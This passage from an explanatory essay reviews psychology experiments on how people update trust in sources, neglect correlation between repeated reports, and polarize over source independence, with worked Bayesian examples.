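Under expectation-based updating, a surprising claim should lower trust in whoever makes it. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested this with short scenarios. In one, Michael, who is either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, says that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. Some participants rated how convincing the claim was, from 0 to 10, before and after learning who had made it. Others rated Michael's reliability before and after hearing the claim.

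The researchers ran both tests twice, first with participants mostly from Lund University's e-mail lists (99 and 131 people) and then on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk (79 in each test). The table gives the average change in points, with the same change measured in standard deviations in brackets.

| Change measured | Lund | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, after learning that the source is reliable | +1.84 (1.31) | +2.23 (1.58) |
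| Belief, after learning that the source is unreliable | −0.72 (−0.49) | −1.73 (−1.08) |
| Trust, after an expected claim | +0.45 (0.49) | +0.51 (0.56) |
| Trust, after an unexpected claim | −1.12 (−0.82) | −0.20 (−0.18) |

The last figure on the right is inconclusive, since the data fit both a fall in trust and no change. The unexpected claims may have surprised the Mechanical Turk participants less than those at Lund. Before learning the source, people in the belief tests rated these claims at 4.3 on Mechanical Turk and 3.0 at Lund. If those ratings are read as probabilities of 0.43 and 0.30, Olsson's equations predict a loss of trust only about a third as large on Mechanical Turk as at Lund.

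Distrusted sources made claims less convincing in both samples. A randomiser's report should leave belief unchanged, so Collins and colleagues conclude that people sometimes treat sources as anti-reliable. Olsson's model allows this, but Bovens and Hartmann's does not. However, participants first read each claim without a source, and they may have assumed an ordinary one. Someone who thinks a claim is 30% likely could reasonably move to 39% after reading it if they assume its source has r = 0.6. If they then learn that the source is a randomiser, they should return to 30%, so their rating would fall even though they never treated the source as anti-reliable.

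In a further experiment with 416 people, the researchers never mentioned reliability. Participants read one claim by a speaker and then rated another by the same speaker on a different subject. Those whose first claim was expected rated the second 0.64 points (0.38 standard deviations) higher than those whose first claim was unexpected. So people use a speaker's claim on one subject to judge how far to trust the speaker on another without being prompted, as a Bayesian would.

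People can also learn from outcomes which sources to trust, even across party lines. In *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), participants began with a partisan bias, but feedback taught them to trust credible sources from either party. Greater uncertainty about the sources' reliability impaired this learning. In *Evidence resistance in polarized information environments*, participants revised their beliefs after fact-checks in a nearly Bayesian way, but they less readily changed their trust in news sources, especially when they saw partisan labels or when the fact-check went against their politics. A fact-check is itself a report, so a reader who doubts the fact-checker has some reason to give it less weight than a known outcome.

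### Signals with a shared component

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, ran the clearest test of double counting, using a task with an exact right answer. They asked people to estimate an unknown number from computer-generated signals. Four computers each produced an independent, unbiased signal. One group saw all four signals. The other group saw the first computer's signal and three reports, each of which averaged that signal with one of the other three.

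Both groups had the same information, because anyone who sees a signal of 100 and a report of 130 can work out that the hidden signal was 160. Suppose the four signals are 100, 160, 180 and 200, which average 160. Participants whose reports average the first signal with each of the others see 100, 130, 140 and 150. Averaging these numbers gives 130, because the first signal gets 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. Over many such tasks, this mistake makes four signals only as informative as about 2.3 properly averaged ones.

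Many participants did something close to this, so their estimates swung too far with the shared signal. Others came close to the right answer. Most had the mathematical skill to solve the problem but approached it the wrong way, and directing their attention to the underlying independent signals improved their estimates a good deal. These results are strong evidence of neglect, since the participants knew exactly how the computers had produced the numbers and had no reason to treat the shared signal as especially good.

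### One expert in four articles

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave people invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four favourable articles that each cited a different expert, and another read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one unfavourable article. A comparison group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated how much they agreed that the economy would improve, from 0 to 100.

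If the experts are independent and each has r = 0.7, four experts against one gives odds of 12.7 to 1, while one against one leaves the odds even. A listener who thinks the articles add no evidence beyond the experts they cite should learn no more from one expert cited four times than from one cited once. Yousif and colleagues ran five experiments with 240 people each. For four of them, the table shows how much higher the ratings were than in the comparison group.

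| Material | Four experts | One expert cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News about Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| News about Japan, with participants naming the sources before rating | +14 | +11 |
| News about a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

In the first three rows, one repeated expert had about 80% to 90% of the effect of four experts. Participants had noticed who the articles cited, since they could later pick out the names much better than chance. Extra information cannot explain the essay result either, because every favourable essay contained the same six facts.

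In the remaining experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked participants whether they would find articles more believable if they cited different sources or the same one. Half chose different sources, a third saw no difference and 16% chose the same source. Among those who chose different sources, ratings rose by 20 points when the articles cited four experts and by 14 when they cited one expert repeatedly. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The result is therefore weak evidence that people ignore a principle they have just endorsed.

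People discounted repetition heavily when the claim was about a bear that only one student had seen, since a reporter who repeats a sighting adds no evidence. Repeating an economic forecast can add evidence, because four journalists might all quote the same economist for being unusually good.

### Whether the neglect survives

Participants' explanations support this. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, report that in earlier studies people often took repeated citation as a sign that the expert was credible. Coady uses the same reasoning to defend followers who choose their leader with care. It justifies some increase in belief, but not as much as agreement among four separate experts would. In the earlier example of a leader who either had r = 0.9 or was a randomiser, endorsements could raise the odds to at most 9 to 1, whereas four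 separate experts of that kind who agree give about 30 to 1.

People may also doubt that four experts are independent, since economists often use the same data. Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* describes a study by Connor Desai's team in which the illusion shrank when people learned how the original sources had used evidence to reach their conclusions. On this account, part of the error in the original experiments came from reasonable caution about the four experts rather than excessive trust in the repeated one.

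Connor Desai and colleagues then tested whether longer repetition would make a difference. Participants read mock social media posts about genetically modified crops. They began with one post on each side and then saw nine more on one side, in three batches of three. The posts cited either a new expert each time or the same expert throughout. The extra posts supported the crops in one experiment, with 132 people, and opposed the crops in another, with 146.

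After the first batch, confidence had risen about equally whether the posts cited one expert or several. It then kept rising with new experts but levelled off with the repeated one. In both experiments the data favoured, by factors of about 7 and 38, a model in which the gap between these conditions changed as posts accumulated. This shows sensitivity to independence, but a Bayesian who gave no weight to repetition would have stayed at the starting level throughout the repeated-expert condition. Participants instead kept the unearned confidence they had gained in the first batch. The researchers excluded people who remembered the experts' names poorly, so less attentive readers may do worse.

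The tendency also appears with real claims. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), 78 American adults each judged 60 real-world claims in a mock social media feed. Almost all of them moved towards the consensus, but only 23% consistently gave more weight to independent sources, according to Connor Desai and colleagues. So people do tend to neglect dependence between sources, but the tendency is partial and variable. They discount repeated reports when one witness is obviously behind them, when the repetition goes on for long enough or when someone explains how the sources reached their views. Otherwise, many discount them little or not at all.

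Outside experiments, too, sources often agree because they rely on the same source. Connor Desai and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of 45 blogs that deny climate science, in which 80% relied on one blog by a self-proclaimed expert on polar bears. The analysis counted citations and did not measure readers' beliefs, so it shows how often readers face this problem but not how they handle it.

### Experts with a shared background

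People seem more sensitive to dependence when it comes from a shared weakness. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,197 British participants, who took agreement between informants as a sign of accuracy and competence even when they knew nothing else about the informants. Participants drew this conclusion less strongly when the informants had a systematic bias. Both responses make sense, because competent people agree more often than guessers do, and so do people who share a bias.

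Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, compared people's judgements with Bovens and Hartmann's model. In each of two experiments, 100 participants heard three economists, one after another, predict a stock market crash within six months. They also heard three biologists predict that Norway's salmon population would grow. After each report, they rated the claim and the reliability of every expert they had heard so far.

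Participants initially gave the crash a probability of about 0.32 and economists a reliability of 0.60. If 0.60 is the chance that an economist is perfectly reliable, and unreliable economists guess by tossing a coin, trust in the first economist should fall to 0.49 after that economist predicts the crash, then rise to 0.66 and 0.73 as the others agree. Participants' trust followed the same U-shaped path. They also raised their trust in the first economist after hearing the others, although the first had said nothing more.

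In one experiment, participants then learned that the experts had all attended the same school, which had either a good or a bad reputation. The bad reputation lowered belief more. This is weak evidence about dependence, because a bad school is a reason to doubt even a single expert. The other experiment is more useful because participants learned whether the experts had attended the same school or different schools, but not whether the teaching was good.

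Belief in both claims fell among people who heard that the experts shared a school, but showed no sign of falling among people who heard that the experts did not. In the first group, the Bayes factor for a fall over no change was 23 for the crash claim and about 1,600 for the salmon claim. A direct comparison of the two groups showed a clear difference only for the salmon claim, so the evidence that sharing a school mattered is weaker for the crash claim than the factor of 23 suggests.

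Trust in the experts also fell. Madsen and colleagues count this as agreement with the model, but with participants' own starting figures, trust should have risen. If the school makes all three economists reliable or all three coin-tossers, belief in the crash should be 0.86 instead of 0.97, but trust in each economist should be 0.79 instead of 0.73. Three coin-tossers would rarely agree, so when the economists are either all reliable or all coin-tossers, their agreement is good evidence that they are all reliable. Trust should fall only if the crash's starting probability was below 0.2. So people adjusted their belief in the crash in the right direction but may have treated dependence as a general reason to distrust the experts.

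This sensitivity seems to persist when experts disagree. *Reasoning about dissent* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2019) used the same scenarios with 100 people but had the third expert contradict the other two. It reports that participants still took account of a shared school.

### Experts who have read each other's reports

People do worse when one expert may have influenced another. Pilditch and colleagues (2020) found that people valued independence between two equally reliable investigators but made little use of it when the investigators differed in reliability. In *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024) examined unequal reliability more closely. Their 80 participants judged whether a patient had a tumour or a suspect was guilty, starting from a probability of 10%. Two investigators, a senior with r = 0.95 and a novice with r = 0.8, both answered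 yes. The second to report had either read the first report or knew nothing about it.

Participants saw more dependence when the later investigator had read the earlier report, rating it 46 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 11 when the investigator had not read it. Yet their final probabilities were almost the same, at 84% and 87% respectively. The 87% is close to the correct answer for independent reports, which is 89%. If the later investigator simply copies the earlier report half the time, the correct answer is 76% when the novice copies the senior and 45% when the senior copies the novice.

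Strittmatter and colleagues also asked how likely the later investigator was to say yes after each possible earlier report. Participants' answers implied some influence even when the later investigator had not seen the earlier report, so a Bayesian network built from those answers showed no effect of dependence either. Participants who perceived more dependence changed their minds less after the later report, but perceived dependence explained only about 4% of the variation.

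A larger study also found that people notice when sources are dependent but barely adjust for it. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, told more than 400 people that a fire investigator, Eric, suspected arson. Participants could then choose to hear from Robert, who had read Eric's report, or Jimmy, who had not. Most preferred Jimmy, except when both men worked for different companies from Eric and examined different evidence; then more people thought the two reports equally valuable. But when participants saw what Robert and Jimmy said, their judgments depended heavily on whether a report agreed with Eric's and hardly at all on whether its author had read Eric's.

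This design may understate people's ability, because everyone saw Robert's report and then had to judge Jimmy's as if they had not. Still, choosing the better source is easier than working out how much less the other one is worth, and people could be good at the first without being able to do the second.

Other results are mixed too. Young, Madsen and de-Wit (2024), in *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence*, cite experiments by Mercier and Miton on restaurant recommendations. People gave less weight to reviewers who shared information or intentions, but not to reviewers who shared ways of thinking. They also cite two studies of sources who pass information to each other, which found mostly no effect.

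### Estimates in groups

When people share estimates, each is both a source and a listener, and two well-known experiments led to different conclusions about whether this makes a group less accurate. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich answer factual questions, such as ones about crime figures, several times each. For some questions the students worked alone, and for others they saw the group's average or everyone's answers between rounds. Seeing others' answers made the students' estimates more alike and the students more confident, but it didn't make the group's average more accurate. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of estimates.

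Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, tested 1,360 people online in groups of 40. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of neighbours, the group's average became more accurate as people revised their estimates. In centralised networks, where one person was connected to everyone else, the average moved towards that person's estimate and was more likely to become less accurate.

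A small example shows how both sets of results can arise. Suppose the true value is 100 and five people estimate 60, 80, 120, 140 and 200, an average of 120. If everyone moves three-quarters of the way to the average, the estimates become 105, 110, 120, 125 and 140. Three measures of accuracy now give three different verdicts:

- The group's average is no better, since it is still 120.
- The members are more accurate, since their average error has fallen from 44 to 20.
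- The range is less informative, since it no longer contains the truth.

Lorenz and colleagues emphasised that the average did not improve, as well as where the truth fell within the range of estimates. The range result matters to an outsider who treats the converged estimates as independent, because their closeness would make the answer look far more certain than it is. But it doesn't mean the members have become worse at the task.

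The average estimate in Becker and colleagues' groups became more accurate because people with better initial estimates tended to revise them less. In the example, if the people who said 80 and 120 keep their answers and the other three move as before, the average falls from 120 to 114. A Bayesian with good reason to be confident should likewise give less weight to others' estimates. This mechanism can fail if confidence is unrelated to accuracy, or if one person's position in the network matters more than either.

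Network shape therefore helps explain when influence does harm, but it only partly explains why the studies disagree. Lorenz and colleagues' groups had no central person, so they were more like Becker and colleagues' decentralised networks than their centralised ones. The choice of measure explains more of the disagreement. Lorenz and colleagues also had far fewer participants, which made a modest improvement in the average harder to detect. Both experiments used questions with known numerical answers, and participants mostly exchanged numbers without giving reasons.

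Discussion lets people exchange reasons as well. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, in which 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires answered eight questions about quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions for a minute each. The researchers found that averaging the answers of a few groups was more accurate than averaging thousands of individual estimates. Discussion made the members of each group dependent on one another, but the groups remained independent. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* discusses a 2025 follow-up that attributes the benefit to groups breaking the problem into parts. For the Eiffel Tower, that might mean estimating the height of one floor and the number of floors.

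### Disagreement about who is independent

People can also disagree about how independent sources are. Voters often hear one political camp assert a claim and another deny it. Young, Madsen and De-Wit (2025) argue in *Belief polarization can be caused by disagreements over source independence* that a Bayesian should move towards the camp whose members seem more independent. Two voters who disagree about which camp that is will then move apart after hearing the same testimony.

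One Bayesian network extends Bovens and Hartmann's model. Members of an independent camp are each reliable or unreliable separately, while a single shared factor makes all members of a dependent camp reliable or none of them. Suppose each camp has three members, each with a 50% chance of being reliable. If all three agree, they multiply the odds of their claim by 27 in an independent camp and by 9 in a dependent one. When the camps contradict each other, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the independent camp. Two voters who both started at 50% but disagreed about which camp was independent would therefore end at 75% and 25%.

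The direction of this effect depends on how likely the members are to be reliable. If that chance is below about 13%, the dependent camp is slightly more persuasive, for the same reason that two positives from one doubtful test kit can be stronger evidence than one positive from each of two doubtful kits. But both camps then provide so little evidence that the difference hardly matters.

Young and colleagues tested the prediction with 351 British participants. Each person judged four invented politicians accused of scandals such as tax evasion. In each case, three commentators said the politician was guilty and three said the politician was innocent. One trio had very similar news sources, ideologies and backgrounds, while the members of the other differed in all three. Participants rated the probability of guilt before any testimony and again after each trio.

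A trio of commentators moved participants 9.3 points towards its view if its members were different from one another, but only 3.9 points if they were similar, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. After both trios had given their views, belief in guilt was 8.0 points lower than at the start if the accusers were the similar trio, and 2.9 points higher if the defenders were. These two shifts average about 5 points. Starting from even odds, the model gives a shift of 3 points if each commentator has a 20% chance of being reliable, and 9 points if the chance is 30%. Participants with a low opinion of political commentators could therefore have been reacting by about the right amount.

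The comparison was unusually easy in the experiment because participants learned which trio was more alike just before they gave their ratings, whereas voters have to work this out for themselves and remember to use it. The same participants also moved in opposite directions on different cases, so the experiment did not bring together people who already disagreed about one pair of camps.

Young and colleagues therefore asked real partisans how independent each side's supporters were. In a British survey of 507 people and an American one of 300, partisans rated their own party's supporters as more independent than the other party's. The differences were large, at 0.87 and 0.82 standard deviations. People who saw the biggest gap in independence had the most polarised beliefs, even after the researchers allowed for strength of partisanship and dislike of the other side.

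Unlike the experiments with invented politicians, economists and fires, these surveys measure views that people actually hold. But they can't show that views about independence cause polarisation, and the researchers' own model gives a reason to expect that polarisation also affects views about independence. Suppose three members of a camp agree on a claim, and a listener initially thinks the camp is equally likely to be dependent or independent. The probability that the camp is dependent rises to 67% if the listener gave the claim a 10% chance beforehand, but only to 57% if the listener gave it a 90% chance. Hearing opponents agree on something implausible is therefore a reason to think that they are repeating each other. Disagreement about an issue can produce disagreement about independence, which then widens the original disagreement. To find out how much each effect contributes, researchers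 would have to follow the same voters over time or change their views about who is independent.
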